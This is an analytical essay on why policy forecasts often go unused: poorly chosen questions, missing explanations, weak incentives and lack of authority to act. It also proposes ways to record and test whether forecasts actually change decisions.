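Forecasts often go unused because they answer a different question from the one decision-makers have. Forecasters in a tournament might be asked whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a certain date, while a minister wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. Similarly, a prediction market might take bets on who will win a takeover battle, when shareholders care more about what the deal will do to their investments. Officials may not even know which risks to ask about. The Swift Centre's executive director, a former adviser at the British Treasury, says that people who build AI forecasting tools for government keep discovering that their users want help finding the right questions more than they want probabilities.

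Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, which could let officials ask exactly what they want to know and include confidential documents. AI could also help researchers build conditional trees, which take people many hours. But officials who don't know what to ask could end up with many more irrelevant answers.

Decision-makers also need explanations. A minister who expects an outbreak, for example, needs to know what would slow it. Story recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, superforecasters he knew worked out useful things, including that a vaccine would arrive soon, but shared most of them on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings rather than on forecasting platforms. The Swift Centre's director thinks forecasting helps most when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart and have to explain why. That discussion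 can improve a decision even if neither forecast is especially accurate, but a tournament that publishes only the average would hide the disagreement.

A detailed scenario can explain how one event might lead to the next. One strategist who advises decision-makers praises *AI 2027* for letting readers follow events step by step, and thinks people are more likely to use a model of the future if they help build it. By one estimate, more than five million people read the scenario. This suggests that the format communicates well, but doesn't show that anyone used the scenario to make a better decision.

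Organisations can lack incentives to use a forecast even when it answers a good question and comes with a clear explanation. Participants in forecasting tournaments want a fair and enjoyable contest, so organisers favour clear-cut questions over important ones. Prediction markets give traders little reason to think about distant or unlikely events, and some reason to keep their arguments to themselves. Senior staff may dislike a system that records how often they are wrong. According to *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, an internal forecasting project normally costs at least six figures, and few employees enjoy forecasting. A company with 100,000 staff can find 100 who do, but a small company probably can't find that many.

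Funders also have incentives, and the Swift Centre's director says they prefer to fund platforms and research reports rather than the slow work of helping officials use forecasts. A training team serving 50,000 British officials and the Bank of England both wanted workshops, but the director could not raise the money to provide them. The Swift Centre sells this kind of help, so its director could benefit from making this complaint, as Story could from recommending briefings over tournaments.

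Finally, the person who receives a forecast may have no authority to act on it. An analyst in the British government can't change policy and has to send a percentage forecast through senior officials and the minister's private office. They may send it back as too technical, so the minister may never see it.

These problems need different remedies. Rewriting the questions won't help if nobody has to respond to the analyst's advice, and a minister's order to use forecasts won't make a question about missile range useful. Britain and American intelligence have each closed an internal forecasting market, but the closures alone don't show which problem caused them.

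### Small and scattered benefits

Some forecasting projects don't aim to inform decisions directly. The organiser of a yearly survey, in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmark scores and company revenues, wants to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and to find out who predicts it best. The organiser spent 18 hours on the 2026 edition, which also took perhaps 20 to 60 hours of other people's time, and called running it a borderline decision. The previous edition produced a useful finding: people who expected advanced AI before 2030 had predicted the year about as well as those who expected it later. A funder might conclude that neither group's record so far is a reason to favour it. Because the survey took two weeks' work or less in total, it can be worthwhile even if it changes few decisions.

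Rosenberg makes a similar argument for larger projects. He compares the institute with think tanks and with Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems. Their work may help many people a little without transforming any single decision. As an example, one commenter says that news organisations stopped giving candidates a 99 per cent chance of winning, as several did with Hillary Clinton in 2016, partly because they began to cite prediction markets. But embarrassment over their 2016 forecasts might have been enough to make them stop.

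The comparison to a think tank is fair, since one wouldn't expect a think tank to show lives saved as a malaria charity can. But supporters of nearly any research could say that its benefits are widely scattered, so the argument gives no reason to fund forecasting over AI safety research or better statistics. The critic also replied that such benefits can be measured, though with difficulty, and that one can at least count how often people look up or cite the work. Rosenberg says the institute has targets for prominent citations. A citation shows that a writer found the forecast worth mentioning, but the writer may have used it only to support a conclusion they had already reached.

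Suppose forecasting research costs $10 million a year and its potential users spend $2 billion a year on AI policy. If forecasts informed all of that spending, they would have to make it 0.5 per cent more effective for their scattered benefits to cover the cost of the research. If they informed only 5 per cent of it, they would have to make that part 10 per cent more effective. The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform wanted estimates of both the share of spending that forecasts inform and how much they improve it. The researcher also thought the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantive with them.

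One of Rosenberg's defenders points out that AI companies fund some of the institute's work on safety planning and have an incentive to spend their money well. Their funding is better evidence of usefulness than a donor's grant, because the companies use the forecasts themselves. But a company might also pay for forecasts to show regulators that it consulted outsiders.

### Records that would show influence

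Cotra's letter about the benchmarks call shows that a useful record can be simple. Some people feared that better tests would speed up AI development, so Cotra asked whether the project would do more good than harm. She said in advance that the main purpose was to check whether most informed people would want to stop the project. Thirty of the 47 people she asked replied: 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Cotra went ahead, so the survey didn't change the decision, but because she had stated its purpose, readers can see which result might have.

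Before seeing a forecast, officials could write down their options, the one they currently favour and the probability at which they would switch. Afterwards they could record their choice and the reason for it. For example, a health minister who planned to refuse funding for DNA screening might write that she would approve it if forecasters expected it to reduce the risk by at least a fifth. If she approved the money after reading an estimate of a third, that would be strong evidence that the forecast had changed her mind.

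People also change their minds without forecasts, so counting every change would exaggerate their effect. A funder could correct for this by giving reviewers forecasts for a randomly chosen half of its grant applications. Suppose reviewers changed their verdict on 18 of 100 applications with a forecast and on 10 of 100 without one. The best estimate would be that forecasts changed eight verdicts, but with so few applications the difference could easily be due to chance. The funder would have to run the experiment for longer, then follow the grants to learn whether the new verdicts were better. The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform knew of no completed randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, but was working on one.

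Confidential work could go through a similar check. The Forecasting Research Institute could register each project with an independent reviewer before delivering the forecast, and let the reviewer question the client afterwards. The reviewer could then publish only totals, for example that three of 20 clients changed their plans, two of them by choosing stricter safeguards. Registering projects at the start would prevent the institute from submitting only its successes.

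The Swift Centre's director would object that discussion can improve a decision by exposing overlooked risks, even when the final advice stays the same. The record should therefore include any new precautions and any reviews that officials agreed to bring forward. If nothing changed, officials should say whether they found the question irrelevant, didn't understand or believe the answer, had no reason to use it, or lacked the power to act on it.
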